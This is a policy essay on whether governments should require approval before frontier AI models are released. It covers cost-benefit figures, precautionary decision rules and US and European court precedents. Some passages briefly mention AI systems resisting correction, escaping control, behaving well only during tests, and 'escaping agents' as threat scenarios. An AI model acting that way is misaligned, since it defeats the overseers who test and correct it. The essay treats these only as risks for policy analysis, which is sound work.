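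Critics also fear how officials would use the power to refuse approval. The risks Bostrom lists include a national security exemption that pushes AI from civilian companies into the military, and an enforcement system that makes a government more authoritarian. A president could approve his allies' models and block his critics'. Written criteria and appeals to a court would limit this but slow decisions. Critics of the Anthropic draft complained that its court process would make it too hard to block anything, so legislators can't fully satisfy both those who fear abuse of the power and those who fear it will be too hard to use.

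The largest developers might control the regulator instead. They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, can offer officials better-paid jobs, and can afford paperwork that would ruin a smaller rival. A captured regulator would approve their dangerous models and keep out competitors, so the public would bear the cost C and get little in return. Supporters can reply that lobbying also weakens audits and disclosure rules, and that legislators can restrict officials' moves to industry and fund examiners independently. These measures reduce the problem, but nobody knows how much they would reduce it for AI.

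Approval based on bad tests could do more harm than good, because customers may give an approved model access to hospitals or power grids that they would have denied to an unapproved one. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria. In his own model, though, testing helps when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. Launching soon after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than any fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge act on the results, as an approval regime would force them to do.

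Delay by itself may not reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates each month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. In Gan's model, slowing down prolongs the first risk without reducing the second, and the risk falls because of safety research carried out during the delay.

In one scenario, a company does only safety research for an initial period, then repeats its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, starting a year late lets it follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, a relative reduction (r) of almost 90%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

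But this result depends on how much protection safety research provides, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured it. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75%. The model's limits on monthly risk and delay can both be met only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as those judgments imply. An approval regime that delayed AI models while their developers did no extra safety work would provide much less protection for the same delay.

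A legislator who can't tell whether r is positive or negative can average the possibilities, because the expected benefit is proportional to r. If the regime is equally likely to cut the risk by 20% or raise it by 10%, the average r is 5% and the break-even probability is 0.41%. If the average is negative, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the regime, and the law's expected harm grows with that probability. Congress could improve the average by repealing a law that was raising the risk, but only if it could tell that the law was doing so. An expiry date would help, since supporters would then have to show some benefit to renew the law.

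### Smaller catastrophes

The calculations so far include only extinction. An approval regime might also prevent a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help, or a cyberattack that shut down the power grid. Preventing these smaller losses justifies the same cost only if they are more likely than extinction would need to be. The table keeps C at $1 trillion and r at 10%.

| Disaster | Loss to the United States | Break-even probability over ten years |
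|---|---|---|
| Extinction | $4.8 quadrillion | 0.21% |
| Attack killing 100 million Americans (Posner's figures) | $1 quadrillion | 1% |
| Disaster killing one American in ten | $480 trillion | 2.1% |
| Another pandemic like COVID-19 | $16 trillion | 63% |

The $16 trillion is a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. Shulman and Thornley use it to argue, without relying on any forecast of unprecedented events, that pandemic prevention pays for itself. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly chance is roughly 1%. To pay for itself on pandemics alone, an approval regime that cost $100 billion a year would have to lower that chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. That would be implausible, since most of the 1% comes from natural diseases. Cyberattacks that each did $1 trillion in damage would be an even weaker reason for the regime,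 because it would need to prevent one every ten years. If each disaster killed 50 people, the number in the Anthropic draft, about 14,000 of them would have to be coming.

Counting large disasters short of extinction can change a sceptic's answer. The sceptics in the XPT follow-up put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, but that of more than 60% of humanity dying at 1%. At r = 10%, preventing existential catastrophe is worth about $75 billion per decade to the United States, even if it would kill everyone, while preventing the death of more than 60% of humanity is worth at least $380 billion. That is still less than $1 trillion, but it would justify a cheaper regime.

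A full calculation adds up p × r × L for each kind of disaster, taking care not to count any event twice. The effect can differ from one to another. Examiners can test fairly directly whether a model helps someone make a virus, whereas a test for a future takeover is much harder to design. In the following example, only the extinction probability comes from forecasters, and the other probabilities and all the effects are invented:

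| Disaster | Probability over ten years | Effect of the regime | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.05% | 10% | $240 billion |
| AI-aided attack killing one American in ten | 0.5% | 20% | $480 billion |
| AI-aided pandemic like COVID-19 | 10% | 20% | $320 billion |

Using the superforecasters' extinction estimate, the total benefit is $1.04 trillion, just enough to cover the regime's cost. More than three-quarters of that benefit comes from preventing biological attacks. A legislator who made this argument would be relying on the risk of such attacks rather than extinction, so she would need evidence that AI makes them much easier and that requiring approval for models would prevent more of them than cheaper measures, such as checking who orders dangerous DNA.

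## Can precaution justify approval when no probability can be trusted?

Break-even calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a usable one for an AI catastrophe. A legislator who agrees with them still has to vote on the law under deep uncertainty, where no single probability for an outcome can be defended.

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both wrote about this problem in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI does horrific harm in the next 50 years may be similar. It could be 10% or 60%, and he sees no basis for choosing between them.

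He also describes a milder problem, bounded uncertainty, in which people can defend a range but no single figure within it. A range is sometimes enough to justify a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. The same test doesn't settle whether to adopt the $1 trillion approval regime. If the regime removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth less than it costs on the superforecasters' estimate ($240 billion) and more on the experts' ($1.9 trillion).

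### Rules that need no probabilities

The best-known rule for deep uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be very cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and one worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

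A person who follows minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what she gets and the best she could have got in the same circumstances, so the rule takes missed opportunities into account.

Maximin and minimax regret can conflict, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the treatment fails. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret from treating the lake is 5, while the largest from leaving it alone is 7 (the lake dies, a loss of 12, when treatment would have saved it with a harm of 5).

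A legislator who accepts a range of probabilities can use a third method. She calculates each option's expected loss using the probabilities in the range that are worst for that option, then picks the option with the smaller loss. This is maximin applied to expected losses, and the result depends heavily on the endpoints of the range.

People can give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude, risk-avoidance, from a dislike of unknown probabilities, and argues that risk-avoidance gives the precautionary principle a better foundation. A supporter of approval who takes this view can accept the estimates and still give the worst outcomes extra weight.

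### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Governments have signed many statements of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group that met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, as an approval regime does.

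Critics say weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because hardly anyone demands complete certainty before acting, and that strong ones contradict themselves. If a government must prevent every possible serious harm, it must also avoid regulations that could cause one. The philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel and the law professor Cass Sunstein have each tried to state a version that has neither problem.

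Gardiner defends maximin, but only under four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the precaution guarantees.
3. The alternatives to the precaution could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters of mandatory approval can answer that it isn't a ban and mostly delays those gains. Gardiner thought the condition could hold for climate change, because cutting emissions is expensive but the world economy can manage it. By that standard, an approval regime that cost $100 billion a year might meet the condition, but not if it also delayed a cure for ageing.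 Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, but Sunstein now finds that example badly out of date.

Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up little, most decision rules favour it, so the case gives little guidance for harder cases. Few people would claim that mandatory approval is sure to prevent an AI catastrophe.

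Sunstein's view of maximin has changed over time. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators who can't assign probabilities to catastrophic risks might do best to follow maximin. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he warned that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. By 2024 he thought maximin made most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not lose a great deal.

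Sunstein gives a good reason for these limits. Imagine a society that faces 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with hazards that are merely very bad but have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards it can be nearly sure of. Still, where waiting would be imprudent, he accepts strong protective measures against an unknown chance of genuine catastrophe, even if people end up taking too many precautions. He names AI as a possible case.

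Steel starts from the requirement that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, and he doesn't rely on maximin. Each version of the precautionary principle then specifies how bad the harm must be, how much must be known about it, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional. For Steel, this means that the same version of the principle must not also count against the precaution, and that cheaper precautions are preferable among those that meet this condition.

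Suppose a legislator holds that the state must require approval for anything that might cause irreversible mass death. An approval law might cause it too, for instance by moving development to less careful builders, so her principle counts against her own law. She can demand stronger evidence of harm, but Steel points out that a fixed threshold of evidence doesn't help if the precaution's own dangers also meet it, so she has to show that they don't. She also has to explain why less burdensome measures, such as audits, wouldn't be enough.

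A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as catastrophic. The reviewer also worries that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because it lets a concern for safety influence how scientists assess a technology, which decision rule is chosen and how regulators apply it. An AI law could have the same problem if examiners made pessimistic assumptions about a model and officials then added a wide safety margin to the result.

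### Does maximin favour regulating AI?

Tokson, the law professor who split AI extinction into steps, applies maximin to AI. He argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. He thinks AI fits this description, so he prefers meaningful regulation to leaving the industry alone or waiting to see what happens. His example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set basic safety requirements for frontier developers. He calls it a small step in the right direction and doesn't argue for licensing. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with two colleagues, makes a broader case for regulating AI as a technology, and not only in particular uses.

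His argument still relies partly on probabilities. He calls the risk "nontrivial" and supports this with the survey in which many researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. Someone who thinks those answers are worthless has no reason to accept that premise.

Maximin also depends on which outcomes the legislator considers. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 310 million Americans, a loss of about $4,400 trillion at the official value of a life, and approval costs $1 trillion. The table shows losses in trillions of dollars. Its last column leaves out the cost of the law because that cost is tiny by comparison.

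| | AI is harmless | Approval averts a catastrophe | Approval causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 4,400 |
| No approval | 0 | 4,400 | 0 |

If the legislator considers only the first two columns, the worst loss is 1 with approval and 4,400 without it, so maximin favours approval. Tokson has this comparison in mind. But if approval could also cause a catastrophe, the worst loss is 4,400 either way, and maximin favours neither option. If she breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst losses, she rejects approval, because that loss is 1 with approval and 0 without it.

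Minimax regret hardly does better. The largest regret with approval is 4,400, when the law causes a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Without approval it is 4,399, when a law costing 1 would have prevented a loss of 4,400. The rule favors rejecting approval by less than one part in 4,000, which is far too little to matter when the losses are so uncertain.

Some people suggest treating every outcome as equally likely when nothing is known. That gives another near tie, with average losses of about 1,467 each way. Sunstein considers this rule arbitrary, and the table shows one reason why. If the legislator splits the middle column into two, one for an AI takeover and one for an engineered pandemic, there are four equally likely outcomes. Although nothing about the world has changed, approval now looks far better, with an average loss of about 1,100 compared with 2,200 without it.

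A range of probabilities can break the tie. Suppose the chance that approval averts a catastrophe is between 0.01% and 1%, and the chance that it causes one is between zero and 0.1%. At worst, the expected loss is 44 without approval (1% of 4,400) and about 5.4 with it. But if the chance that approval causes a catastrophe could also be as high as 1%, the worst-case losses are 44 without approval and 45 with it. The legislator therefore needs evidence that one danger is more likely than the other.

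### Which scenarios are credible?

Nearly everyone who defends precaution limits it to credible threats. Without that limit, a government would have to guard against the magic powers that Pascal's mugger claims to have. Gardiner's fourth condition sets this limit, and European courts likewise do not let officials act on a purely hypothetical risk.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as whether the hypothesis is coherent, how much it explains, and whether it resembles anything that has happened before. He says a threat can be plausible even if people think it nearly impossible. This helps supporters of approval who can describe a mechanism but not estimate its likelihood, though it also helps opponents who can describe mechanisms of their own.

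Sunstein also points out that if officials can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they must know something about its probability. The legislator said she had no usable probabilities, but she can't apply maximin until she decides which scenarios are too unlikely to include. That decision is cruder than an estimate of 3%, but she has to defend it with the same evidence.

For AI, that evidence includes the break-ins of 2026 and the theory that capable systems will resist correction. Supporters of approval think this is enough to make a catastrophe credible. Their opponents can point to evasion of badly designed laws and to regulators who approved things they shouldn't have. Such failures are familiar and can't fairly be dismissed as fantasies. But an ordinary regulatory failure must still lead to mass death, and in most scenarios it does so through dangerous AI. For example, development moves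 to a careless builder whose system escapes control, or hospitals trust an unsafe system because it was approved.

A critic who thinks AI could never cause a catastrophe therefore can't use most of these stories. If she removes the middle column because such AI is impossible, she has to remove most of the last column too. She can still object to the $1 trillion and argue that humanity may need advanced AI to survive some other threat, since that doesn't require AI to be dangerous. Critics who accept that AI is dangerous have a stronger case, because they can say that requiring approval would make a real danger worse. Supporters could answer some of them through the law's design, for example by covering military systems or making agreements with other countries, but they would still need evidence that these provisions worked.

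### When expected losses become infinite

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting people against a very bad future is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis puts no limit on what they should pay for that protection.

The theorem compares how quickly disasters become less likely with how quickly they become worse. If θ = 2, as in one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, a tenfold fall in income makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Suppose each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before. Multiplying value by probability then gives 100/1,000 = 0.1, 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, and so on, which adds up to a ninth. But if each further fall is only ten times less likely, the terms are 10, 100, 1,000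 and so on, and the sum grows without limit.

The second distribution has what statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman argued that people should expect a fat tail when they have few observations, because they can't rule out that the future varies much more than the past. He could get a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer depended on the limit he chose.

William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing everything. Societies don't do this, as their modest spending on asteroid defence shows.

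Nordhaus objects to Weitzman's theorem for much the same reason that people object to Pascal's mugging, although Weitzman reached fanaticism through the standard mathematics of risk. Capping the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. The earlier calculations had such a cap, because they counted only Americans now alive and gave each life a fixed value. But with a cap, the result depends on the probability again, so a legislator can't use the theorem to avoid estimating it.

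Good outcomes may have fat tails too. Sunstein's *Maximin* lists fat tails among the conditions that can make the maximin rule attractive, but adds that a technology may also offer "miracles", which have a low or unknown probability and an extraordinarily high payoff. A legislator who worries about unlikely disasters from AI therefore has to explain why she ignores unlikely benefits, such as cures.

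### Policies that help whatever the risk is

Narayanan and Kapoor instead respond to the lack of reliable numbers by recommending, in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their April 2025 paper, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, builds on this to argue that society should become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever causes it. They favour measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening cyber defences. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including through licensing, partly because they think dependence on a few companies would make society more fragile. They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary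 technology.

Other writers on precaution have had similar ideas. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who preferred minimax regret to maximin, recommended "dual purpose" measures against climate change that would also improve the local environment, so the spending would bring some benefit even if the main danger never appeared. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* recommends rules for particular uses of AI, along with ways to compensate people who are harmed, because broad rules might obstruct useful applications.

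These are sensible ways to avoid waste, but a policy can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still do very little if the risk is high. The reader who commented on their 2024 essay worried about this. Judging policies only by how well they work if the risk is high would be just as one-sided. A law that stopped all frontier development might look good if the risk were 50%, and terrible if it were one in a million. A legislator who wants a robust policy has to consider how badly each option could fail at both ends of the range.

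### Waiting to learn

She could also postpone the decision. Uncertainty may shrink as researchers study the systems, and until 2023 the White House advised agencies, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data. It also noted that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that an agency without the data to assess a rule usually can't calculate the cost of waiting either.

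On the earlier figures, each year without an approval regime saves $100 billion. If approval would remove a tenth of the risk, the protection lost in that year is worth about $190 billion on the experts' estimate and $24 billion on the superforecasters'. Waiting a year therefore loses more than it saves on the experts' estimate, but not on the superforecasters'. If most of the danger lies after 2040, waiting might cost little on either estimate.

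In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but might lead to a disaster through misuse, and that some industries can't easily abandon once they adopt it. In the model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose from adopting it before learning whether it is safe. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they may cause.

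This supports gradual deployment, and approval is one way to enforce it. But in the model, applying the same restriction to every industry is generally not enough, which gives some support to rules for particular uses. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster.

How much a legislator learns by waiting depends on where the evidence comes from. Laboratory tests can continue while a model is unreleased, but some problems appear only when millions of people use it, so restricting use also slows learning. She may also learn very little about the most important disagreement, since FRI's follow-up to the XPT gives little reason to expect the two camps to converge by 2030, and agreement could take decades.

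Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* treats precaution as buying an option. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Extinction is the clearest case of such a harm. Most of the harm from an approval regime is reversible, since people can still get a useful system a year late. But Sunstein notes that both regulating and not regulating can cause irreversible harm. For example, patients may die before a delayed cure arrives.

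The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the legislator's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If she acts early, her measures may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if she waits for strong evidence, she may leave society unprotected. Forecasts of the risk that future systems will add are always speculative to some degree, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out, because there can't be conclusive evidence about a system before it exists.

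### Could an approval regime pass these tests?

The $1 trillion regime fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it would waste nearly all of that money if AI were harmless. A narrower regime might pass. Suppose officials had to approve only the few most capable models each year, and examined only whether they could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Suppose this cost $10 billion over ten years, and that without it there was a 50% chance of an AI-aided attack that did $100 billion in damage. If the regime cut that chance by a fifth, to 40%, it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage (50% × 20% × $100 billion), which would cover its cost even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

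These figures are invented, and the saving depends on the claim that examiners can prevent a fifth of such attacks. A narrow regime could also miss the dangers that worry its supporters most. Testing whether a model helps with a virus is weak evidence of whether it would resist being switched off or break out of an internal test. Covering those dangers too would make the law more useful if the risk is high, but more expensive if it isn't.

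An expiry date limits the harm a mistaken law can do. A law that lapses after two years costs at most $200 billion at the earlier rate, and Congress can decline to renew it if it does harm. This matters because Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate effectively, even compared with earlier new technologies. To decide on renewal, legislators would need to know which models examiners had refused, what was wrong with those models, and whether developers had built them elsewhere. The absence of a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law had worked, because on the experts' estimate there would be about a 99.9% chance of no extinction in any two years even without it. Some damage could also outlast the law, since companies that have moved abroad may not return.

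The last design would pass the law now but require approval only after specified evidence appears. For example, the approval requirement could take effect when an independent examiner finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The country would pay for little besides the examiners if AI never reached that level, and Congress wouldn't have to start writing a law during an emergency if it did.

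Such a trigger has to be precise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises research milestones that others had proposed for AI policy, because it was unclear what would count as reaching them. One could argue that existing reports had already reached them. If a law's triggers were that vague, officials and companies would argue over whether it had taken effect.

Somebody outside the company also has to see the evidence in time. According to the chronology that Yudkowsky and his co-authors give, a law that waited for public evidence of OpenAI's escaping agents would have taken effect about three months late. Triggers therefore need outside testing and prompt reporting from the beginning, including for models that a company uses only internally. Even then, they would work better for dangers that examiners can measure, such as cyberattacks, than for a takeover by a system that behaves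 well during its tests. For that danger, legislators have to choose the trigger before anyone can show which test result would be an adequate warning.

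## How much expert disagreement may a legislature act on?

Even a carefully designed approval law would take effect while experts still disagreed about the danger it was meant to prevent. American courts usually let a legislature act despite such disagreement, unless the law restricts speech or another fundamental right. European courts require more evidence, though not proof. Courts can uphold a law that is unfair to the people it restricts, so the legal tests answer only part of the question.

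### What American courts allow

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) arose from a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1902 the city's board of health ordered residents who had not been vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him $5. At his trial he offered to prove 14 claims, 11 of them about the harm that vaccination could do, but the judge excluded them all.

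The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice John Harlan wrote that the legislature must have known of the opposing medical theories and "was compelled, of necessity, to choose between them". Judges could strike down a health law only if it had no real or substantial relation to public health, or if it plainly invaded a constitutional right.

In *Jacobson*, however, most doctors had supported vaccination for nearly a century, and smallpox was spreading in Cambridge when the board acted. The case therefore shows that a legislature may overrule a minority of experts to fight a known danger. Legislators who required approval for AI would be acting on a danger that has never materialised, without a clear majority of experts behind them.

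Later rulings on economic laws are more permissive. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc* (1993), satellite-television operators challenged a rule under which their need for a local franchise could depend on whether the buildings they connected had the same owner. The justices applied rational-basis review, the test for most economic and social legislation. Under this test, a law stands if any conceivable facts would make it reasonable, and Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification. Oyez's *FCC v. Beach Communications, Inc* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas as writing that the assumptions behind a law may be wrong, provided they are arguable.

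A franchise is a kind of licence, so the rule in *Beach* resembled an approval requirement. Thomas also said courts should leave legislators room to draw lines and to deal with a problem one step at a time. If Congress required approval only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer whose model was just above the threshold would have little hope of overturning the requirement under this test. Supporters could defend the law by pointing to the break-ins of 2026 or to Carlsmith's argument, without having to show that a catastrophe had any particular probability.

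Courts have also deferred to legislatures on medical questions that affect individual rights. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion, although the ban had no exception for the woman's health and doctors disagreed about whether the method was sometimes safer. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislatures have wide discretion where medicine and science are uncertain. He added that courts should not accept Congress's findings uncritically, and acknowledged that some were wrong.

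Seven years earlier, the same court had struck down a similar Nebraska law and treated the doctors' disagreement as a sign of risk to women. Turner (2008), in *Gonzales v. Carhart*, records that the 2007 vote was five to four. The majority included Samuel Alito, who had replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, a vote against the Nebraska law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that major medical associations opposed the federal ban and no comparable group supported it. Turner also quotes Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, who complained that the court had elsewhere refused to let Congress change constitutional law through "bogus fact finding".

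In 2022 the court ended the constitutional right to abortion, but it kept Kennedy's principle, which it cited in June 2025 in *United States v. Skrmetti* when it upheld Tennessee's ban on certain treatments for transgender minors. The principle favours legislators who want to require approval for AI, but it would equally protect a legislature that did nothing in response to the same disagreement.

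### Why an agency needs more evidence than Congress

Officials who write rules under an existing law have less freedom than a legislature. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but OSHA had little evidence about doses below 10 parts per million. It presumed that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and set the lowest limit companies could feasibly meet.

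In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a new limit on workplace benzene exposure set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure level more likely than not posed a significant risk. He said a 1-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might act on a 1-in-1,000 chance that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour would be fatal. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, but OSHA has since used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a benchmark.

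By that benchmark, even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 looks significant, since it is almost four times as high and covers roughly a lifetime. An industry witness in the benzene case estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, an annual risk of at most 11 in a million. The superforecasters' estimate is equivalent to an annual risk of 49 in a million. Stevens did not decide whether the witness's figure was significant, because OSHA had made no finding about it.

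OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or calculate an exact probability. Stevens said the agency could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1-part-per-million limit again, this time with a finding of significant risk.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by writing the burden of proof into the law. Stevens noted that Congress had already required companies to prove some toxic substances safe, but had not done so in OSHA's statute. An AI law could require developers to prove that their models are safe, but it should also specify how safe they have to be. Stevens warned that if OSHA could regulate without finding a significant risk, Congress might have given it unconstitutionally broad power. A law that required a new department to approve only "safe" models, without further guidance, would invite the same objection.

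### When a law restricts speech

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Because games count as speech and the ban depended on their content, the court applied strict scrutiny. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), this meant California had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted it could not show that violent games directly cause harm to minors and asked the court to accept a prediction instead. The court refused and called the state's proof ambiguous.

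A law that rested on expert surveys would be hard to defend under the same test, because researchers who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% are making a prediction that other researchers dispute. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether judges treat an AI model as speech.

Courts have only begun to decide how free-speech protections apply to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down, on free-speech grounds, a state law against deceptive election content made with AI. That law regulated what people could publish, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts would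 treat a requirement to test a model before release.

An older dispute over encryption is a closer parallel to AI licensing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision. Developers who want to publish a model's weights could make Bernstein's argument. The government could answer that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights for their ideas.

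The reason for refusing approval would probably matter too. A rule against releasing models that can break into computer networks targets what they do, and courts usually apply a more lenient test when a law burdens speech only incidentally. Refusing a model because it is too persuasive or spreads false claims looks much more like the law in *Brown*.

### The European test

European judges ask for some scientific evidence even when a law does not restrict speech. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, that farmers mixed into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance, pass it to bacteria in people and make related human medicines useless. But its scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

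Pfizer sued and lost in 2002 (*Pfizer Animal Health*). The court said that officials may not base a precaution on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. They do not need conclusive proof, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk, even if its size and reality remain uncertain. Here the data included an experiment in which resistance had spread between bacteria in live rats.

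The Council could also depart from its committee's conclusion, but only if it gave reasons that met at least the same scientific standard. The judges explained that scientific legitimacy does not give scientists a democratic mandate, so elected and accountable institutions must decide how much risk society accepts. But they ruled out a target of zero risk, because no company could ever show that it had met it.

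If the European Union wanted an approval regime for AI, it would therefore need a serious scientific assessment first. It could use the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, along with tests of whether models help with weapons or evade their developers' controls. The evidence for biological and cyber risks would probably pass more easily than the evidence for extinction, because nobody has observed anything like the rat experiment that shows how an escaped system would lead to extinction. But resistant infections from antibiotics in feed were also a forecast when the Council acted, and European judges generally overturn such a choice only for an obvious error.

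### Must every reasonable citizen accept the reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor would hold governments to a higher standard than either set of courts does. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a government needs better grounds for restricting people than "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Political philosophers call this kind of principle public justification, and it allows the state to restrict freedom only for reasons that reasonable citizens can accept. For example, a government could not justify banning Sunday work on the grounds that God commands rest, since citizens of other faiths or none have no reason to accept that.

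Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about policies that place heavy burdens on particular people. If a government stops developers from publishing their models' weights, small companies and researchers who rely on such models lose a lot, and officials should be able to explain why they imposed the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor are less strict about low-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, where they think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecasts.

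Tokson replies that the principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate a great deal of existing law and block most new regulation. Reasonable people dispute the evidence behind minimum wages, drug laws and many pollution limits, and a legislature could do very little if each of those people had a veto.

A defender of public justification can answer by separating values from facts. Everyone accepts that preventing mass death is a good reason for a law, so a company that doubts the 3% estimate is disputing a fact. The religious case is different because only one group accepts the reason itself. On this reading, public justification allows most of the laws Tokson worries about, but it also allows an approval regime for AI.

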